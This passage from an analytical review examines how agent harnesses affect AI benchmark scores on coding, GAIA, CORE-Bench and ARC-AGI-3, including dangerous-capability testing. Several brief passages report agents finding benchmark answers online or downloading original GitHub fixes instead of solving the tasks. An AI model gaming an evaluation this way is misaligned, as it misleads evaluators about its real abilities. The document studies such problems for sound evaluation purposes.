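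*Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026), a small trial by the software developer Naresh Jain, found a sharper contrast. Jain asked OpenAI models to build a web service that finds products and passes requests to an ordering system. A run succeeded only if the service passed all 178 acceptance tests. The harness combined guides, such as exact interface specifications with worked examples, and sensors, which were tests that gave the agent feedback as it worked. The agent never saw the answer key for the acceptance tests.

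GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, succeeded in 3 of 10 runs without the harness and in all 10 with it. If the harness made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. The stronger GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all 10 runs either way, but the harness raised its average cost from $0.41 to $2.68 and nearly tripled the time it took. Luna with the harness cost $0.27 per run, a third less than Sol without it.

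So the stronger model got no visible benefit, but its score had no room to improve. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%, so even a useful harness might not have shown any effect. The result could have been quite different on a task that Sol failed half the time.

Luna's failed runs also came close to passing. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), an AI agent's blog post about the trial, reports that Luna's rejected runs passed 94.8% of the functional checks. In some, the service returned the wrong status code after a timeout. In others, it added an unexpected header to its messages or read a setting under the wrong name.

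An all-or-nothing score magnifies small errors like these. If a model had an independent 0.7% chance of failing each of 178 checks, it would pass them all only 29% of the time. A harness that caught nearly every error would bring that rate close to 100%, while raising the pass rate on any single check by less than one percentage point. Jain's trial suggests that a harness can make a weaker model much more reliable on work it can almost do. The trial does not separate the effect of the specifications from that of the feedback, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better information about what to build.

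### Where the very large differences come from

Some studies report much larger harness effects than these. Claw-SWE-Bench, by Zheng, Han and colleagues, has 350 tasks in eight programming languages. Liu and Han report that one fixed model's scores on it varied by 27.4 points across five harnesses. In another comparison on the same benchmark, changing how the harness connects to the benchmark moved the score by twice as much.

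besthub.dev's *Breaking the SWE‑bench Score‑Only Myth* describes how that comparison worked. With a minimal adapter, the model GLM 5.1 had to write its changes as a patch, a text in a strict format that lists which lines to remove and add. It scored 19.1%, and 69.1% of the patches could not be applied. With the full adapter, the agent edited the files directly and software worked out the changes afterwards. The score rose to 73.4%.

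If those failed patches are a share of all tasks, only 30.9% of the model's patches were usable, and it solved 19.1% of the tasks. About 62% of the usable patches were therefore correct, which is fairly close to the model's 73.4% score with the full adapter. Most of the 54-point gap would then come from the patch format rather than the model's ability to find the fault. An interface like that would probably hold back a strong model too, unless it could write the format reliably.

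Small samples can also create large differences between harnesses. In *FrontierHarness Eval*, the cloud company Runta tested Kimi K3 in 12 harness configurations on 30 tasks each. Success rates ranged from 50.0% to 66.7%, a difference of five tasks. If 13% of outcomes change between reruns, as Liu and Han found on their hard tasks, the gap between the best and worst of 12 identical harnesses would average about 15 points by chance.

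Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1* describes a far larger test, with 22 harnesses, five models, 62 tasks and four attempts at each. The best-value harness was different for each model. For a given model, the most expensive harness cost between 1.8 and 5 times as much per task as the cheapest.

Limited context is a more genuine cause of large harness effects. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two versions of one harness. One kept the full conversation, while the other shortened old tool results as the context filled up and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The second version solved more tasks on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, when the context window was small. When the window was large, Qwen3.6 did about equally well with both versions on these benchmarks, but it still made more progress with the second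 on FeatureBench, another coding benchmark.

This gain comes from procedure, since shortening the history adds no information. It shrank on Verified and Pro when the same model had more room in its context, and it could shrink for the same reason as newer models come with longer contexts. But longer tasks would fill those contexts too, so the gain might reappear on larger projects.

Training can also tie a model to a particular harness. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on transcripts from one harness lost up to 29 points in another. Models without this training varied far less. Absorption might therefore make a model more dependent on the harness it trained in, at least if the model learns that harness's exact tools and routines instead of a general way of working.

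### Harder tasks and weaker models

Hard tasks are not always enough to make the choice of harness matter. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of the difficult SWE-bench Pro benchmark, compared three harnesses: mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. The harnesses scored within 1 point of each other for GLM-5.3 and within 2 for Kimi K3. For a third model, Inkling, OpenCode beat Pi by 7.5 points (95% interval 4.7 to 10.2). It solved 66 tasks that Pi did not, while Pi solved 18 that OpenCode did not.

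All three models worked on the same tasks, so task difficulty alone does not explain Inkling's larger gap. The near-tie for GLM-5.3 also makes the huge effect for GLM 5.1 on Claw-SWE-Bench look more like an adapter problem than a general feature of GLM models.

Weaker models seem more sensitive to the harness, but a richer harness does not always help them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on chains of requests, where each request builds on code the agent wrote earlier. It compared mini-SWE-agent with Codex, OpenHands and Pi. No other harness completed more chains than mini-SWE-agent with any model. For Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, Codex and OpenHands scored within 5 points of mini-SWE-agent.

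The exception was GLM-5.3-Flash, probably the weakest of the four, which apparently made more mistakes when it had more tools. It completed significantly fewer chains in all three other harnesses, and 29 points fewer in Codex. Its regression rate, which reflects how often new work breaks something that worked before, rose from 26% to between 36% and 62%.

Weak models can gain a lot from a harness, as Luna did, or lose a lot, as GLM-5.3-Flash did. Jain's harness specified exactly what the service had to do and tested the result, while the harnesses in the BOBA study mainly changed which tools the model had. This may explain why the results differed, although the studies also used different models and tasks. If so, the spread between harnesses could narrow with stronger models even where the average harness did little to help weaker ones.

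A bad harness can hurt strong models too. *The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 in two harnesses. One required the model to explore, plan, implement and check in a fixed order, and stopped any command still running after 20 seconds. The other gave the model a shell and let it choose its own time limit.

The paper *Freehand* claims that fixed workflows help weaker models and hold back stronger ones. Alfred and Bob tested this by running two models on eight tasks, in a rigid harness with a fixed workflow and a flexible one without it. Both models passed every ordinary task in both harnesses. On a program that took 35 seconds to build, the rigid harness succeeded in one of four attempts and the flexible one in all four. They did not find that the workflow helped the weaker model, Haiku, which also did better without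 it. However, most of the tasks were too easy to show a difference.

### How memorised tasks can hide a harness's effect

Most of these studies use public tasks with public solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) says the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen its tasks or answers in training. It also reports flawed tests and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI found examples of every frontier model reproducing an original fix or problem statement word for word when given little more than the task's ID.

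A good harness helps an agent find the faulty code, try a change and notice when it fails. A model that has memorized the fix can write it without this help in any harness that lets it edit the files, so it gets the same score on that task in all of them.

A simple calculation shows how large the distortion could be. Let m be the share of tasks that a model has memorised and solves in any harness. On the rest, it succeeds with probability r in a poor harness and s in a good one. The measured gain is then

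(1 − m)(s − r).

Suppose models solve 40% of the tasks they haven't memorised in a poor harness and 60% in a good one. A model that has memorised nothing gains 20 points from the good harness, or 0.81 in log-odds. A model that has memorised 70% of the tasks, and solves those in either harness, goes from 82% to 88%, a gain of 6 points, or 0.48 in log-odds. The good harness helps both models equally on tasks they haven't memorised, but its benefit seems smaller for the second model even in log-odds, which correct for the ceiling on scores but not for memorisation.

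Newer models have had more chances to see a benchmark from 2024, so memorisation could explain some of the narrowing in the published scores, but probably not all of it. Memorisation alone would reduce a 20-point spread to 4.4 points only if the Opus models had memorised 78% of the tasks, which is more than they solved in the worst harness. Other causes could include better models, more similar harnesses or the way the scores were collected.

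Arjmandi's results are useful here because memorisation can hardly explain them. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed about half of the private and recent tasks, so a better harness had room to help, yet neither model showed a clear average difference between harnesses. But the intervals allow for effects of several points, and Opus's results went in opposite directions on the two kinds of task, which suggests that the harness affected individual results.

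Leaked solutions can also exaggerate a harness's benefit. When Liu and Han first let agents use the web, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the original fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. If only one harness had allowed web access, finding the answer online would have looked like a large gain from that harness. Even without the web, agents can find the human solution in a copy of the project's later history. Epoch AI therefore blocks the network and deletes all history recorded after the issue, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

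## Agent leaderboards and the GAIA benchmark

Switching harnesses usually changed a strong model's score on fixing software bugs by only a few points. The differences are much larger on leaderboards for other kinds of agent work, and on one benchmark the newest model gained the most from a new harness.

That benchmark is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a team at Princeton University. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describe 21,730 runs, each an attempt by one agent at one task. The runs cost about $40,000 and cover nine models and nine benchmarks, from web navigation and customer service to scientific programming. Earlier results were hard to compare because researchers had tested four or more of the models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

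HAL mostly uses scaffolds written for particular benchmarks. On some benchmarks it also runs a general-purpose scaffold, the HAL Generalist Agent, for comparison. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search the transcripts for problems. They found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task, and they discarded one customer-service scaffold because of leaked data.

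### Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard

CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. The agent gets a paper's code, installs its dependencies, runs it and answers questions about the output. HAL's standard scaffold here, CORE-Agent, has prompts written for the task. In late 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted an alternative that runs the model inside Claude Code. The table lists four Claude models in order of release, with their scores from the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard and the gains calculated from those scores.

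| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9% | 46.7% | +17.8 | +0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 | −0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | +24.4 | +1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 | +1.57 |

Results for three of the four models suggest that the gain grows as models improve, even when measured in log-odds. *The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) lists only those three and concludes that newer Claude models benefit more from Claude Code than older ones do. The fourth model, Opus 4.1, doesn't fit this pattern, because it had the best score of any model in CORE-Agent but did worse in Claude Code.

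The size of the gains also depends on the baseline. HAL's page on *CORE-Agent* includes runs with a larger reasoning budget. Against those runs, the gain is 13.3 points for Sonnet 4, zero for Opus 4.1, 17.8 for Sonnet 4.5 and still 35.6 for Opus 4.5.

The benchmark has only 45 tasks, and each score comes from one run. If we treat the runs as independent samples, Opus 4.5's gain from Claude Code has a 95% interval of about 17 to 54 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the difference between its gain and Sonnet 4's has an interval of about −9 to 45 points, so the evidence that Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 more than Sonnet 4 is weak.

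Grading errors don't explain the gain either. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the HAL team, reports that a manual check of Opus 4.5's answers found eight tasks where the automatic grader had penalised valid answers. The team credited those answers and dropped a ninth task because a dataset was no longer online, which raised the score from 78% to 95%. HAL lists no such correction for CORE-Agent, so its 42% is not comparable with the 95%. But even if CORE-Agent had also answered all eight tasks correctly and received no credit for them, its corrected score would be only about 61%, 34 points below the 95%.

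Nor did Claude Code win by spending more. Its run with Opus 4.5 cost $87, compared with $169 for CORE-Agent.

### A better harness or a worse baseline?

The HAL team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. If the tuning is responsible, a harness can contribute more as models improve, at least when one company builds both. If the instructions are responsible, much of the gain comes from removing scaffolding that the model no longer needs, as the fading claim predicts.

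Opus 4.5 scored 33.3% with the Generalist Agent, according to HAL's page on *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, which is lower than its score with CORE-Agent. The Generalist Agent lacks CORE-Agent's instructions, so the lower score suggests that those instructions were not the main obstacle. However, both scaffolds use smolagents, a software library from Hugging Face, so they may share a weakness unrelated to the instructions.

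A separate test of Opus 4.5 suggests that Claude Code has no general advantage. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares commercial harnesses with the ones METR normally uses. It measures a model's time horizon, which reflects how long a task the model can complete, based on the time a person would need. For Opus 4.5, METR's harness was a simple ReAct loop. METR resampled the results many times, and Claude Code did better than that loop in 50.7% of the samples.

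METR also ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the highest-rated one. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of the samples, and this difference wasn't significant either. A shortage of tokens probably didn't limit Claude Code's performance, since a budget four times as large barely changed its result. METR's baselines were also fairly strong, because each model used whichever of two scaffolds had worked better for it in preliminary tests, ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5.

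Opus 4.5 nearly doubled its score when it moved from CORE-Agent to Claude Code, but on different tasks it did no better in Claude Code than in a simple loop. The simplest explanation is that CORE-Agent suited Opus 4.5 badly and that many competent harnesses would have beaten it, though the difference in tasks leaves this unsettled. Running Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard in ReAct would test this explanation.

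The METR results also count against a large benefit from joint training, since both companies had optimised their harnesses for their own models. But METR tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might be much better at using Codex. The commercial harnesses may also have been at a disadvantage because people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more work, although there was no user to respond.

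### Cost, and effects that differ between models

Gundlach and colleagues analysed HAL's scores together with the cost of each run. In the most extreme cases, switching from the Generalist Agent to a specialist scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that algorithmic progress makes a given level of performance about ten times cheaper each year, so a hundredfold saving would equal about two years of progress. However, some specialist scaffolds raised accuracy only by using many more tokens.

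An earlier attempt to value scaffolds used training compute instead of price. According to Gundlach and colleagues' summary, Davidson and colleagues (2023) found that some methods of improving a trained model raised performance as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute would. They estimated that LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible sequences of actions, was worth about a tenfold increase. By this measure, a scaffold could keep its value while adding fewer points, if further points also took increasing amounts of training compute to gain. But the 2023 estimate can't show whether a similar scaffold would be worth as much on a current model.

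Gundlach and colleagues also found that a scaffold's effect can depend heavily on the model. On GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant, switching from the Generalist Agent to a research scaffold helped some models and hurt others. But on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own code made every model tested cheaper to run and more accurate. The specialist scaffolds may fit their own benchmarks too closely, in which case their gains would not carry over to other work.

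Donahue tested whether the gap between scaffolds changes as models become more capable, using 44 pairs of results, mostly from HAL. Each pair compares two scaffolds on the same model and benchmark. The gap between the two scores rose by 0.24 points for each additional point on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the general capability measure that Ramp's comparison also used. This is an increase of about 8 points over the range of models tested.

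This is weak evidence that the gap grows. Donahue gives no margin of error, and the figure is the same whichever scaffold won, so random differences always count as gaps. Three of the benchmarks have 50 tasks or fewer. On a test that small, two equally good scaffolds with a true success rate of 40% would differ by about 8 points on average.

Measuring in points also makes the gaps look smaller for weak models, whose scores are close to zero. On CORE-Bench Hard, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 4.4% with the Generalist Agent and 11.1% with CORE-Agent, a gain of 6.7 points. In log-odds, that gain is 0.99, about the same as Sonnet 4.5's gain from Claude Code, which was 24.4 points. Gemini's gain amounts to just three tasks, so it may be luck, but the comparison shows how point gains could rise with model strength even if scaffolds helped every model equally in log-odds.

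*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small test of three models in four scaffolds on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. For each model, only the scaffold changed. The best and worst scaffolds were 20 points apart for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and 27 points apart for the much older GPT-4o. With 15 tasks and one attempt at each, 20 points is a difference of three tasks.

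### Does the model or the scaffold matter more?

Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did, after accounting for price and benchmark. But stronger models tend to cost more, so accounting for price probably removed part of the difference between models.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Differences between models accounted for 88% of the variation in ability, differences between scaffolds for 8%, and the fit between particular models and scaffolds for 4%. Results for SWE-bench Verified were similar where enough models and scaffolds overlapped to separate their effects.

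These percentages depend on which models are in the sample. If the models on Terminal-Bench were only a third as spread out in ability, their variance would fall to a ninth of its current value, and the scaffolds' share would rise from 8% to about 37% even though the scaffolds were no more useful. A leaderboard that mixes old and new models therefore tends to make scaffolds look unimportant, but the scaffold may matter a great deal to someone choosing between this year's best models.

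Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reanalysed a larger set of HAL results and found it about equally likely that models varied more than scaffolds or the reverse. They also estimated how reliably the benchmarks rank agents, where 1 means that chance and test conditions don't affect the ranking. Reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, but 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models, because a different scaffold could change their order.

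Adding tasks doesn't solve this problem. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

V(model) / (V(model) + V(fit)/n),

where V(model) is the variance between models, V(fit) is the variance in how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal and a benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability can never exceed 0.67. Most HAL benchmarks use only two or three scaffolds, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10.

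None of these analyses tests whether gains from scaffolding shrink as models improve. The share of variation that scaffolds account for doesn't show whether they help strong models more or less than weak ones. For example, that share could be large even if scaffolds helped all models equally.

### A controlled test on GAIA

Starace tested the fading claim directly, using GAIA questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The study used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2. It compared three scaffolds:

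- ReAct, the same kind of loop that METR used.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which the model plays three roles: one writes a plan, one carries it out with tools, and one accepts the answer or asks for more work.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without using tools, then starts afresh with the plan and the tools.

The table shows accuracy at Level 2 and the gap between the best and worst scaffold at each level. It leaves out 314 attempts that failed because of a software fault.

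| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap at Level 2 | Gap at Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 | 13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 | 3.8 |

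Starace had registered four predictions. The only one that clearly held up was that at least one model would have a gap of 10 points or more at Level 1. Starace also predicted that stronger models would have smaller gaps. Among the Claude models, this was true at Level 1, but at Level 2 the strongest model had the largest gap.

The third prediction was that planner-actor-rater would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. At Level 2, its advantage was statistically clear only for the Claude models. The fourth prediction was that planning first would help most on questions with attached documents. Only 16 questions had such documents, and once Starace excluded the faulty attempts, the prediction failed for every model at both levels.

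Starace concludes that the elicitation gap is "not guaranteed to shrink as models improve". This cautious conclusion seems right, but several features of the study weaken the case that the gap grows.

The software fault affected only the Claude models, and only in the two planning scaffolds. If the affected attempts count as failures, the Level 2 gap falls to 14 points for Opus, 10 for Sonnet and 20 for Haiku, so Opus no longer has the largest. The true gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points. Leaving the affected attempts out assumes they would have succeeded as often as the others, but some of the faults arose after the software had removed older material from the model's context, so those were probably long attempts at hard questions.

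A more serious problem is that ReAct browsed the web page by page, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. As Starace acknowledges, comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effect of the procedure with that of the tools. The planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them with each other better isolates the effect of the procedure.

In that comparison, the gap shrinks as the Claude models get stronger. At Level 2, planner-actor-rater beat planner-then-executor by 26 points with Haiku, 3.5 with Sonnet and 1.3 with Opus. In log-odds, these leads are 1.15, 0.17 and 0.09, so scores nearing the maximum don't explain the decline. At Level 1, the gap was 25 points for Haiku and less than 3 for Sonnet and Opus. Gemini, however, scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor at Level 2, a difference of 0.71 in log-odds, so even strong models can be sensitive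 to procedure.

The large gain for Opus over ReAct may therefore have come from better access to the web. ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt at Level 2, compared with 8.8 and 6.4 for the planning scaffolds, as one might expect of an agent that has to click through pages. It also wrote more text, so extra output does not explain the planning scaffolds' advantage. If the search tool was responsible, the study fits the pattern elsewhere that gains from access can last while gains from procedure fade. Gemini and GPT-5.5 gained less, perhaps because they already did well with the browser.

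Starace also switched off the models' reasoning to limit costs. The planning steps may have replaced some of the reasoning these models would normally do, so the scaffolds might matter less in ordinary use.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Developers and governments test whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The elicitation gap matters most in these tests, because a malicious user may find a better scaffold than the testers did. On CORE-Bench Hard, whose tasks are harmless, the reported score of Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 95% in about a week without any change to the model. A similar error in a test of dangerous capabilities would lead testers to badly underestimate the risk.

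Evaluators know about this problem. METR treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds, according to Starace. It spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested, and less on the others. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that further development would pose low risk if trends held, based partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation. An outside evaluator may have to rely on the developer because the developer has had more time to learn how to get the most out of a model.

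METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex suggests that METR's standard scaffolds did not miss a large gain available to any paying customer. But scaffolds that perform equally well can all still be much worse than the best possible one.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, compared the strongest model in a basic loop with the strongest agent that used an outside developer's scaffold. The gap on SWE-bench was widest in late 2024, when scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. By late 2025 the gap showed signs of closing. The institute could not tell whether scaffolds were becoming less useful, the benchmark was running out of hard tasks, or scaffold developers had not yet caught up with new models. Historically, even the newest model in a basic loop had not matched the previous generation's best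 agent.

Some safety measurements are less sensitive to the scaffold than others. Starace cites a study by Gringras that tested six frontier models on safety benchmarks and found only small scaffold effects when the test format stayed the same. However, such benchmarks often measure whether a model behaves safely rather than how much it can do.

Even if the average gain from scaffolds fades, testers can't assume the gap is small for a particular model and task. Starace suggests running at least one alternative scaffold, since a large change in the score would show that the original result is fragile. Scaffolds can also spread without the models they were built for. Gundlach and colleagues note that Claude Code's scaffolding was accidentally leaked in March 2026, and that a leaked scaffold could make many other models more capable if it doesn't depend on a specific model.

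## Unfamiliar puzzles and olympiad mathematics

The ARC-AGI puzzles, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, require almost no knowledge of software or the world, unlike coding and web-research benchmarks. A scaffold can't raise a model's score on them by looking up facts, so any gain must come from helping the model reason, remember or experiment.

### Games without instructions

The newest version, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small video games. Each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and either presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win. The designers relied only on ideas that everyone has, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for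 "go". They included a game only if at least two of ten members of the public finished it without having seen it before.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful human finishes a level in h actions and the AI agent takes a, the level scores

min(1.15, h/a)².

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels carry more weight. Suppose a game has five levels with weights from 1 to 5. If an agent matches the human on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and doesn't finish the last two, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 25%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. Because the score combines completion with efficiency, it isn't a success rate, and its log-odds are only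 a rough guide.

The foundation's official test gives every model the same short prompt and no tools. At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation had also hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, and then tried them on the rest. One harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three that the builders had targeted, so this harness apparently carried over to one new game but not the other, although the foundation concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games.

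### What the provider's adapter changed

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest turns.

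OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and it replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history instead of deleting its beginning. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while the model used a sixth as many output tokens. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

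When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses on its unpublished semi-private games. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the gains calculated from them.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
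|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

At maximum effort, the adapter raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. Although ARC Prize normally runs each test once, chance can't explain a gap this large at all six effort levels.

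The adapter gave the model its own earlier thoughts and a summary of what it had already seen. It added no tools, no facts about the games, and no prescribed way of working. All of this came from within the run, but it is new information for any single call to the model. In this sense, the adapter is closer to providing access than to prescribing a procedure. It also saves work, which explains the lower cost. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on games it solved in both harnesses.

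Retained reasoning may not be the main cause of the gain. With effort set to "none", Astra should have produced little or no hidden reasoning for the adapter to keep, yet it still gained 61.5 points. Compaction, or some other difference between the harnesses, must then have caused most of the gain at that setting. Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no effort than with low effort, perhaps because a model without hidden reasoning writes more of its reasoning in its visible reply, which the Standard harness does carry forward.

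The adapter's gain for Astra fell from 80.5 points at low reasoning effort to 35.9 at maximum effort, or from 5.4 to 3.7 in log-odds. More reasoning on each turn apparently made up for part of the lost memory.

The two settings seem to have helped the much stronger Astra more than GPT-5.6 Sol, adding 36 points compared with 25, though on different games. This is poor evidence that elaborate scaffolding becomes more valuable as models improve, because the Standard harness removes something the model has learned to rely on, and the adapter mostly restores the conditions under which OpenAI trains and sells its models.

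Models have nevertheless improved quickly without the adapter. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% for Astra. Part of the improvement seems to come from better note-taking. Astra created a compact notation for each game to record the lengths of moving parts, the coordinates of the controls and the order of the planned moves. This is an example of absorption, because the model does some of what the adapter does, but even at maximum effort Astra's notes fell far short of the adapter.

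### Supplied procedures and a stronger model

In another test, ARC Prize let Astra run code in a sandbox. For a maze with guards, the model wrote programs to find its way, then to handle combat, and then to predict the patrols. If models can build their own tools like these, a developer's ready-made procedures should stop helping.

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested this idea in September and October. His general agent runs OpenAI's Codex with a shell, Python and files, and it uses the same code and prompts for every environment. He compared it with three variants on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games:

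- Stop and report changes one instruction. The agent should stop when it is unsure, and a script then reminds it of the goal and tells it to go on. No human answers.
- Scripted resets add a rule that the script, and not the model, restarts a level after a lost game.
- The game-specific agent sorts its records by level and attempt, has to keep a written account of how the game works, and also leaves resets to a script.

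None of these adds rules or solutions for any game. The general agent already knew the reset rule and could have organised its files the same way, so the comparison mainly tests differences in procedure. The table shows scores averaged over two or three runs. The last two columns use these scores to compare the game-specific agent with the general one.

| Model and effort | General agent | Stop and report | Scripted resets | Game-specific agent | Gain in points | Share of shortfall removed |
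|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% | 25.6 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% | 20.7 | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% | 21.4 | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% | 8.3 | 79% |

The gain from supplied procedures, measured in points, fell by two-thirds between the weakest and strongest configurations. But without the procedures, the general agent with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort was only 10.4 points short of a perfect score, and the procedures removed most of that shortfall. Measured in log-odds, the gain rose from 1.1 to 1.7. The gain in points therefore shrank because scores were nearing the maximum, and the procedures were at least as effective with the stronger model.

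At extra-high effort, giving GPT-5.5 the game-specific procedures raised the general agent's score by 20.7 points, about as much as replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which raised it by 20.4. Switching to the better model was much cheaper, since GPT-5.5 with the procedures used nearly four times as many tokens, weighted by price.

In every row of the table, the variants that scored higher also used more tokens, so extra computation could explain some of the procedures' benefit. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the game-specific agent used nearly seven times as many tokens as the general one, but with GPT-5.6 Sol it used only 1.7 times as many. Rodionov does not claim to separate the effect of using information better from the effect of thinking more. Success also increases token use, because an agent that reaches later levels has more left to play.

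The model had already read that it should restart after losing and otherwise avoid resets, but letting a simple script make that decision still closed between a third and three-fifths of the remaining gap to the game-specific agent. Even a strong model apparently follows some rules it has read less reliably than a few lines of code would.

Some of these procedures may suit only ARC-AGI-3, where Rodionov developed the stop-and-report instruction. He also tested the instruction on text mazes that he had not used to choose it, and it raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points. On Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks, its effect ranged from −1.5 to +2.2 points.

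In the maze tests, only the stronger model benefited from practice. Seven practice mazes before the real one lowered GPT-5.5's score by 2 to 9 points, depending on the variant and effort, but raised GPT-5.6 Sol's by just over 2 points at extra-high effort.

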